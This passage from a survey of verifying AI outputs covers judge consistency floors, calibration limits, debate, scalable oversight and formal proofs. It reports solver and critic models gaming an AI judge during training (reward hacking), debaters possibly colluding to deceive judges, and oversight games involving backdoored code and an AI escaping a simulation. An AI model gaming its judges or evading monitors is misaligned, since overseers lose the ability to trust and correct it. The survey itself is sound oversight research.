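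All of this assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones the judge grades. If people label the easier cases, the judge's measured error rates will be lower than its error rates on the rest. The result is also only an overall error rate, which doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong.

### What contradictions prove

Some errors are visible without labels. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 answers out of 100, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one judge is at most 85% accurate on this set.

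*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic. The method works out every combination of error counts that fits the observed verdicts, and it raises the alarm only if at least one judge falls short of the required accuracy in every combination. It therefore never gives a false alarm, but it doesn't identify the faulty judge. It also can't detect a shared blind spot, where the judges agree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that complete agreement is consistent with every possibility, including that every verdict is wrong.

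Gorbett and colleagues get some information out of agreement by asking about each claim twice. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. A model that accepts the false claim has either accepted the true one as well, and so contradicted itself, or rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Two models can therefore accept the same false claim in four ways:

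false agreement = both contradict themselves + only the first does + only the second does + both flip

An auditor who doesn't know which claim is true can still recognise the first case, because both models accept both claims. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than that.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a claim and its opposite, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the auditor can certify 6 shared errors without labels. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and their verdicts look exactly like those of two models that got the pair right. Swapping which claim is true would turn these errors into correct judgments without changing any verdict, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can certify more than 6 shared errors.

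The share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim is also an upper limit on false agreement, but it is nearly useless because two competent models will agree on most pairs. For the models' own answers, the median limit ranged from 71% to 94% depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The floor caught 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' answers, but mainly because the models answered yes too readily and therefore often contradicted themselves. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the floor caught 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what both models accepted after the correction was false, but the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

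A low floor therefore doesn't show that shared errors are rare. Training a verifier to answer consistently can remove its contradictions without correcting the underlying errors, which become flips. The floor then approaches zero whatever the true rate of shared error, so it is least informative for the verifiers that appear most reliable.

The pairs also have to be exact opposites. "The patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has bronchitis" can both be true or both be false, so accepting both is not a contradiction. If a solver answers 12, a safe pair is "the answer is 12" and "the answer is not 12". If a verifier accepts both, its verdict on that item is uninformative, although 12 may still be right. Phi-4-Multimodal often accepted both yes and no as answers to the same medical question, so it would have failed this kind of test.

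### Ranking the answers that both models accept

The floor counts some shared errors but doesn't help find the hidden ones. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the two models' internal activations. It takes the claims that both models' probes accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. Like the probes earlier, the detector is scored by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5.

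The detector scored 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it had trained on, but versions of it scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets they had not seen. On simple factual statements, a person who reviewed the tenth of accepted claims that the detector ranked highest would find 78% of the shared errors if the detector had trained on similar statements, and 38% if it had trained on the other datasets. One version of the detector did worse than guessing in about one in six tests on new datasets.

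A detector that read only one model's activations worked just as well, so the useful signal is each model's own uncertainty. A simpler method ranks claims by this uncertainty, measured as how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. It scored 0.77 with one type of probe and 0.71 with the other, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. All these methods require access to the models' activations, which outside users of a commercial model usually don't have.

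### Disagreement among attempts

An auditor who sees only answers can ask for several to the same question and measure how much they vary. On average, this variation tracks difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their difficulty measure, which uses an answer key, with an estimate that needs no labels, they found the same trends in verification.

Researchers can also measure uncertainty for each judgement. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calculated a range of plausible scores for each one, wide enough to include the human score a chosen percentage of the time. The judge's errors tended to be larger when the range was wider, with a correlation of 0.58 over 1,918 judgements. The width depended more on the document than on the judge, so it seems to reflect how hard the document is to score.

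These signals miss errors that a model makes every time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common such errors are on professional finance exams and calculations from financial tables. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and in sets of three variants, such as versions with the options reordered or the question rephrased or translated. The table divides the results at a consistency of 0.8 out of 1, a common cut-off for filters of this kind.

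| Answers across variants | Share of all results | Share that are wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 90% | 6% | 60% |
| Inconsistent | 10% | 34% | 40% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning, since about a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong. But most errors were in the consistent group, because that group is so large. Keeping only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Requiring perfect consistency would hardly lower it further, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

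A second model didn't remove the problem. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159. If their mistakes had been independent, that number would have been about 45. The study's 23,170 results come from only 800 questions, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be if each result came from a different question.

*Too Consistent to Detect* studied the extreme case, in which 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's standard answer and all are wrong. Althoubi cites its result that a detector based on how much the answers vary in meaning scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.46 on errors that did not. The second score is below chance because correct answers sometimes vary a little, while these errors never do.

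Other signs of confidence can even reverse their meaning. In Althoubi's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right when extended reasoning was off, but a sign that it was wrong when reasoning was on. A warning threshold that an auditor sets in one mode could therefore flag right answers and miss wrong ones in the other.

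*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that a judge's logical consistency is a strong proxy for its accuracy. This is compatible with the less favourable finance results if the aim is to compare judges. A judge that often contradicts itself is probably a poor one, so consistency can help to rank judges even though it doesn't reveal the errors that the best judge repeats.

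In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it in roughly this way to choose judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Their checks uncovered responses that had been cut off and one judge that flagged invented facts where no other judge did. On six of seven measures, two small judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether any of the judges is right, because no dental hygienist has graded the responses.

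### Letting models decide what needs checking

A developer could also have models sort the work, sending some questions to a fixed check and others to a judge or a person. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this sorting. Four models from three companies read 832 conditions from sources such as the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent, and had to say whether a fixed procedure could settle each one. For example, comparing two dates can settle whether a notice went out within three days, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement.

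The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. They often disagreed on the legal texts, but they erred in different directions, so their unanimous judgments were reliable. When all four called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time.

On the credit agent's 73 rules, every model leaned towards calling rules mechanically checkable. The models gave that label to between 29% and 71% of the rules that need judgement. When they all agreed, they were right only 83% of the time, on a set where calling every rule checkable would be right 67% of the time. Mistaking a rule that needs judgement for a checkable one is more dangerous than the reverse, because a rule that goes to a fixed check never reaches anyone who might notice the mistake.

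One of these rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent without having obtained it. The rule names a database field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so looking it up would only confirm what the agent had written.

Rhodes also tried to validate the fixed checks by comparing them with a reference judge. Checks that agreed with the judge on one set of cases also agreed with it on new cases, but this agreement was only weakly related to whether the condition was checkable. The judge had the same blind spot as the models it was meant to correct. Repeating the reading five times didn't help either, because on the 20 rules that reached this test, stability across the readings separated checkable rules from the others no better than chance.

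Experimenting on the check itself worked somewhat better. Rhodes accepted a check only if it read fields that the agent can't write, gave a different result when those fields changed, and gave the same result when only the wording changed. This rejected five of the seven rules that the panel had wrongly approved, but it automated only 27% of the rules, compared with 56% for unanimity, and was right about 85% of those. These figures are rough because they are based on 24 judgement rules from a single agent.

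### Why labels are unavoidable

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that some quantities can't be estimated without labels at all. The theorem concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, its calibration gap at that level is ten points. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap over all answers. For any method that estimates it without true labels, Wang shows that

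worst-case average error of the estimate ≥ min(L, 1) / 2

Here L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. If L is at least 1, the estimate can be off by 50 points, no matter how many queries the method uses or how capable its judge is.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the questions, the model's answers, its stated confidence and every other signal from it are the same, but the correct answers differ. For example, if a model always reports complete confidence, its calibration error is 0 in a world where it is always right and 1 in a world where it is always wrong. A method without labels gets the same data in both worlds and returns the same estimate, so it must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

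The 50-point figure applies only to extreme cases like this. Wang's proof uses a second world in which the gap is equally large at every level of confidence, but a model that reports 90% confidence can't have a 100-point gap, because its accuracy must be between 0% and 100%. In less extreme cases, the argument gives a smaller minimum error. If a model reports 90% confidence and could be right either 90% or 80% of the time, any estimate is off by at least five points in one of the two cases.

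The theorem also assumes that nothing ties the model's output to the truth. In practice something usually does, and in Wang's tests more confident answers were more often correct. Signals that need no labels can therefore be informative, but the theorem rules out knowing how far to trust them without either labels or an assumption about how they relate to the truth.

One-sided limits such as the consistency floor still hold because they only bound the rate of shared error and don't estimate it. The floor is the same in both worlds, and the true rate is at least that high in each, though in the worse world it is far higher.

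Unlike the theorem, the floor also uses the fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true. Suppose a verifier accepts both claims in every pair with 90% confidence. It is right exactly half the time, whichever claims are true, so we can calculate without labels that its calibration gap is 40 points.

Detecting miscalibration with labels gets harder as models improve, because errors become rare. Wang shows that miscalibration about as large as the error rate cannot be detected until the number of labels times the error rate reaches about 1. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 answers contains one error on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

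The auditor can get a more accurate estimate by using the model's confidence to choose which answers to label, instead of choosing at random. The estimate's error then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels instead of the cube root. With 200 labels, an error rate of 16% and L equal to 1, Wang's formulas give an error of about three percentage points instead of nine, ignoring constant factors.

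### An audit with 200 labels

Suppose a verifier has graded 10,000 answers from one solver, and an auditor can only check whether 200 of them are correct. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step uses one of the methods described here. The procedure assumes short answers that a program can compare.

1. The auditor uses the current solver, real problems and the verifier's normal prompt, and keeps the labels away from anyone who tunes either model.
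2. The verifier judges each answer and its exact opposite. If it accepts both, the developer can discard that verdict without spending a label.
3. The verifier also solves each problem five times without seeing the solver's answer. This shows whether its own attempts match the answers it accepted.
4. The auditor divides the answers into three groups and labels a random sample from each. The largest sample comes from the answers that every signal supports, since any errors there are otherwise invisible.

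The table gives invented results. Its last column shows how often the verifier's own attempts produced the same wrong answer as the solver.

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in group | Own attempts that match the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, all five attempts match | 7,000 | 120 | 9 | 525 | 100% |
| Accepted, some attempts differ | 1,000 | 40 | 16 | 400 | 20% |
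| Rejected | 2,000 | 40 | 28 | 1,400 | 5% |

About 925 of the 8,000 answers the verifier accepted were wrong, so its precision is about 88%, plus or minus five points. The auditor can therefore rule out a claim that 95% of accepted answers are correct. The false acceptance rate is 925 out of 2,325 wrong answers, or 40%, plus or minus about 11 points.

The last column helps the developer choose a remedy. If the verifier committed to its own answer first, it would accept about 525 + 80 + 70 = 675 wrong answers instead of 925. The difference suggests anchoring, but it is about as large as the margin of error, so the auditor would need more labels to be sure. Most of the remaining errors are in the first group, where the verifier makes the same mistake every time. Asking it again, or in a different order, won't expose them. The developer needs a verifier that doesn't share the mistake, or an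 outside anchor.

The auditor is also least certain about the first group. Nine errors in a sample of 120 are consistent with a true error rate of about 4% to 14%, or roughly 250 to 1,000 wrong answers in the group. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the group could contain about 170 wrong answers.

The audit could miss a blind spot in a narrow subject. If a topic makes up 1% of the first group, there is a 30% chance that the 120 labelled answers include nothing from it, and the verifier could be accepting every error there. An auditor who suspects a particular topic should reserve some labels for it. The audit can't detect errors that the labellers share, and it doesn't show which of the 9,800 unlabelled answers are wrong.

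The results also go out of date. A stronger solver makes errors that are harder to catch, and training against the verifier produces more of the errors it accepts, so the auditor needs new labels after either change.

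## Experiments on overseeing work the judge cannot do

Even when we know where a verifier fails, we still need a way to check the work there. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Most proposed solutions give a weaker judge extra help, such as an opponent who points out errors, a small piece of the work to check, or a test that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. How much this helps depends on whether the addition has the same blind spots as the judge.

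### Debate and what it assumes

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers, each trying to convince a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer once the opposing model has pointed it out, rather than find it alone.

Complexity theory offers some support for debate. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may be unable to find a winning argument even when one exists.

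In practice, debate relies on at least one debater detecting the flaw. Suppose a solver makes 100 errors, and a critic built from the same model detects 60 of them. If the judge upholds 54 of the critic's objections and finds no other errors itself, it accepts 46 errors. A judge that upheld every valid objection would still accept 40. Longer debates wouldn't reduce that number, because neither the debaters nor the judge detected those errors.

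Assigning one debater to attack every answer doesn't solve this. A debater that finds no flaw has to invent one, even when the answer is correct, so its objections do little to help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive on subjective questions when they defend positions they hold. If this is also true of factual questions, a false belief shared by both debaters would put the one defending the truth at a disadvantage.

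### A strong critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which no model has to defend a position it judges false. A model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker model, usually from the same family, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw the solution and the solver's defence of it, but no critique.

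The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for its two verdicts. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall (the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it). A judge that accepts every answer scores badly because it catches none of the wrong ones.

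| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points |
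| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences could be due to chance. A simpler prompt for the judge improved its verdicts under consultancy and reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejection hardly changed.

The Gemini result is the most relevant here because the judge could solve only about one puzzle in eight. However, these puzzles let the judge check a criticism without finding the right rule. If the critic says that a proposed rule fails on one of the example grids, the judge can look at that grid.

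Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the last two pairings it wasn't. The judge must also check what the critic says. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It mostly summarised the two sides instead. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

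Rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairings where debate helped. Verdicts after a single critique matched those after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. A second independent solver arguing for its own solution did not adequately replace a critic. It made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

### The same model in every role

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, so that one model wrote, criticised and judged the solutions. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

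| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Solution and defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Debate still helped when all the roles shared weights, but the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to about 3. The larger model apparently catches a few more errors when it criticises a solution before judging it. Most of the original gain came from giving a weaker judge a stronger model's opinion.

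With a critic, both judges scored about 84, close to the critic's own score. The critic mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, so it had probably missed the remaining errors too. If the judge is about as accurate as the critic, a developer might consider using the critic's verdict directly. A developer would keep a separate judge because the stronger model may not be trustworthy, but the critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead.

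Other tests of debate with AI judges gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing claims about little-known technologies. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 chose the right claim 90% of the time, up from 85% before. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, but the small Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

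Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss each debate before deciding. They gave some judges true background beliefs and the others false ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from several models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels from 58% to 64% but did not improve it in the uniform ones. The judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come entirely from using different models.

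In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of small judge models did better after debating than its strongest member did alone.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, using the same weights for both roles. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

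Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy on new problems fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up under further training. In both cases, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

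In Zhou's self-training loop, errors that the judge accepted became more common. Here, the critic earned a reward for exposing tricks that fooled the judge. It had the same weights as the solver, and evidently recognised enough of these tricks to slow their spread. It couldn't expose errors it didn't recognise, which may explain some of the remaining gap to training on true answers. But the solver also got less training, because half of each batch went to the critic's role.

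The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also restricted what the critic could explain. A developer without an answer key could still notice a critic that always wins, but it would be much harder to notice one that unfairly wins slightly too often.

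The difference in ability was also modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained solver about 75%. The solver exploited a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues used debate only to grade finished solutions.

Lechner and colleagues show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes when models learn from debate. They construct problems on which a learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes over a long run. These results are worst cases, not predictions for any particular model, but they show that a judge with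 a low error rate can still lead a learner to make many mistakes.

### Larger gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. In this system, the overseer's chance of winning is

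1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer whose rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's wins one time in eleven. The researchers then related the models' ratings in each game to their general ability, measured by their ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
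| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The estimates assume the best number of oversight stages. In the first stage, a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. The chain succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages' results are independent, three stages that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed 51% of the time.

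Measured against guessing, debate was the least successful of the four games, though its success rate of 51.7% was by far the highest. A judge who flips a coin picks the right side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate is therefore only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect judgment.

A more encouraging result was that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, because the questions were equally hard throughout, the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. To show that debate helps a judge assess work beyond its own ability, an experiment would need to make the questions harder as the models improve.

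Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. The method would fail if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge or if they made the same honest mistake.

### People as judges

People should be less likely than another language model to share a model's blind spots. Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on general-knowledge questions after longer conversations. The participants may simply have answered the questions they could and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That would combine their knowledge with the chatbot's without requiring them to detect its errors. The benefit will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

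Recchia and colleagues then tested people on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, subjects they knew little about. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after questioning a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The chatbot was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answers.

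Showing participants the chatbot's arguments for both options didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did help when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Arguments for both sides may therefore reduce deference even when they come from a single model.

The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answer online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Neither group did better than GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time.

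After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming them can make its conclusion seem more credible. Bonuses for correct answers didn't remove the effect.

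This resembles the anchoring seen in AI judges, but the remedy for those judges, having them commit to their own answer first, would help little here. Gozel found that commit-first judging passes on the judge's own errors, and the participants in the first study did barely better than guessing on their own.

Carro and colleagues report better results for people judging debates. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Among people who heard from a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Some of the rise may therefore be a return toward chance. Combining people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65%. Voting did not significantly improve the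 AI judges' accuracy.

The consultant in this experiment had to defend a false claim half the time, which made it easy for debate to do better. A more realistic comparison lets the AI defend the answer it considers right, as GPT-4 did for the freelancers. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had outperformed that kind of consultant. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this either.

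### Small checks that settle a dispute

A judge who can't assess a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line before. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "witness of incorrectness" for something that proves an answer wrong and that a judge can check using only a short excerpt. A witness might be a counterexample to a claimed lemma, a failing test case, an algebra mistake, a contradiction between two passages or a case that a proof overlooked.

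Marro and colleagues use witnesses to compare models on mathematics that people can't fully grade:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to find a fault in either, and the question is dropped if a fault is confirmed.
2. A second model answers the question. The first model either accepts the answer or names a specific error in it. It may also object that a key step is missing or too vague to check, so a solver can't win by being obscure.
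3. A panel of other models rules on the objection. If the panel disagrees, people decide, looking only at the disputed point.

A confirmed witness proves that an answer is wrong. If the critics don't produce one, a stronger critic might still find an error, and a mistake that all the models share will pass. The people won't see that mistake either, because they only rule on objections that divide the panel. They don't see a valid objection if the judges unanimously dismiss it.

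The rankings of eight models stayed stable and agreed well with conventional tests, even when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. This supports using the method for ranking models, but it's weaker evidence that the accepted answers are correct, because an error that every model makes and none detects has little effect on the rankings.

Some subjects have few witnesses, meaning specific pieces of evidence that a judge can check. Marro and colleagues give subjective evaluation as one example, since no excerpt can prove that a story is dull. Another is a claim that something exists, made without producing it, because disproving the claim would require ruling out every possibility. In medical images, the disputed detail may be hard to see, as MirageCheck's weak results on expert-level questions suggest.

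A judge can also pick small checks at random instead of waiting for a critic to object. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when passing such checks justifies accepting a claim. Each check needs a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, however cleverly the model answers.

Suppose a conference schedule has 20 requirements and violates one of them. Someone who checks five at random will miss the problem 75% of the time. The random-vector test for matrix products works much better, because each test with a random vector of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five independent tests miss it at most about 3% of the time. Random checks are therefore efficient only if an error shows up in many of the places one might look, or if the check is designed to spread it across many places.

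If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct claim will pass five checks only about 90% of the time. Splitting up the work can cause other problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

There is no known limit on how often an AI verifier will accept a false claim, since it may miss the same error every time. Checking each line separately makes the task easier, but it doesn't guarantee such a limit for errors the verifier can't detect.

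### What tests and formal proofs guarantee

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) classifies verification methods by where their standard of correctness comes from. Yin treats a second language model as external but not independent, because it makes similar errors to the first, and gives its verdict the same standing as a model's verdict on its own work. This seems too strict. The error correlations measured between different models are well below 1, so a second model catches some errors, although its verdict is still not an independent standard of correctness.

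Passing a test shows only that a program gave the expected output for one input, and that expected output may be wrong or may not match the task description. Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programs from the benchmark BigCodeBench, and after the transcripts revealed such mismatches, they built a corrected version. A model's objection can therefore help correct the outside standard used to check answers, if somebody investigates it.

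Checking proposed answers can also fail to show that others are missing, a gap Yin calls the completeness blind spot. Substituting 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't show that −3 is also one. Repeating the substitution or doing it more precisely won't help, because it tests only the proposed answer.

A formal proof can close this gap. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If the statement to prove is that 3 and −3 are the only solutions, the kernel will reject a proof that leaves out a case, however convincing the solver makes it sound.

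Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what the user meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and a model writes the requirement that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The model left out the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input.

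The gap can also appear between steps. Yin discusses a system in which a language model translates each step of its reasoning into Lean separately. Because no formal statement covers the whole problem, the kernel can confirm every step even if the steps omit a case. Proving one formal statement of the whole problem avoids this, but someone still has to write that statement correctly.

Yin's small case studies point to the same weakness. In one, a checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model under examination gave it the wrong subproblems to check. The checker's verdicts on those subproblems were sound, but they didn't show whether the final answer was right.

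With a formal proof, the judge thus only has to read the statement being proved, which is often much shorter than the proof. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't eliminate shared blind spots. If the model that misunderstood the request also reviews the formal statement, it may approve its own misunderstanding. Trying the statement on simple cases offers some protection. In the sorting example, a reviewer who asks whether an empty output is acceptable for the list 3, 1, 2 will see the missing condition at once.

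Many questions cannot be stated formally. Yin argues that diagnosis and fact-checking can at best rely on reliable outside evidence, because no set of rules can establish that nothing in the world has been overlooked.

### When to stop trusting the overseer

When no check is good enough, a system can fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Doing this too rarely lets errors through, but doing it too often makes the system useless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a rule that adjusts how often the system falls back as results come in.

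An AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it expects the action to be. A group of overseers, which may be weaker models, also score each action and the safe fallback. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

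The number λ sets how cautious the system is. At zero, it ignores the overseers, and as λ rises, it chooses the fallback more often. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the failure rate the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 1, a failure raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions offset one failure.

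Adding up the updates over T actions shows why the rule works:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ stays below some limit, the last term shrinks toward zero as T grows, and the average loss can't stay above α. The rule keeps λ below such a limit as long as the fallback is safe and enough caution always leads to it. The guarantee holds even if future cases don't resemble past ones or someone chooses them to cause trouble. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that had been made deliberately harmful, and the failure rate stayed close to the target.

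A shared blind spot can undermine this in two ways. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the fallback, the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ will block it. If the scores differ only slightly, λ must be so large to block the action that it also blocks many useful ones.

The second weak point is the loss, because the rule controls only the failures the system observes. If the observer is a model that misses 60% of failures, a target of 5% allows a true failure rate of 12.5%. Each missed failure also counts as a success and makes the system less cautious.

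The target is also an average, so a disaster can still happen even when the method meets it. The method works best for work where each failure is tolerable and soon becomes apparent without a model's help, such as software that crashes in use.

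## Records of AI checking AI in real work

Outside the laboratory, AI verifiers mostly check work that has no answer key. Gozel's audit of evaluation software shows how developers set up their judges, but measuring how well the checks work in use requires a standard to compare the verdicts with. In existing records, that standard is usually the opinion of people who did the same checking.

### A legal examination marked twice

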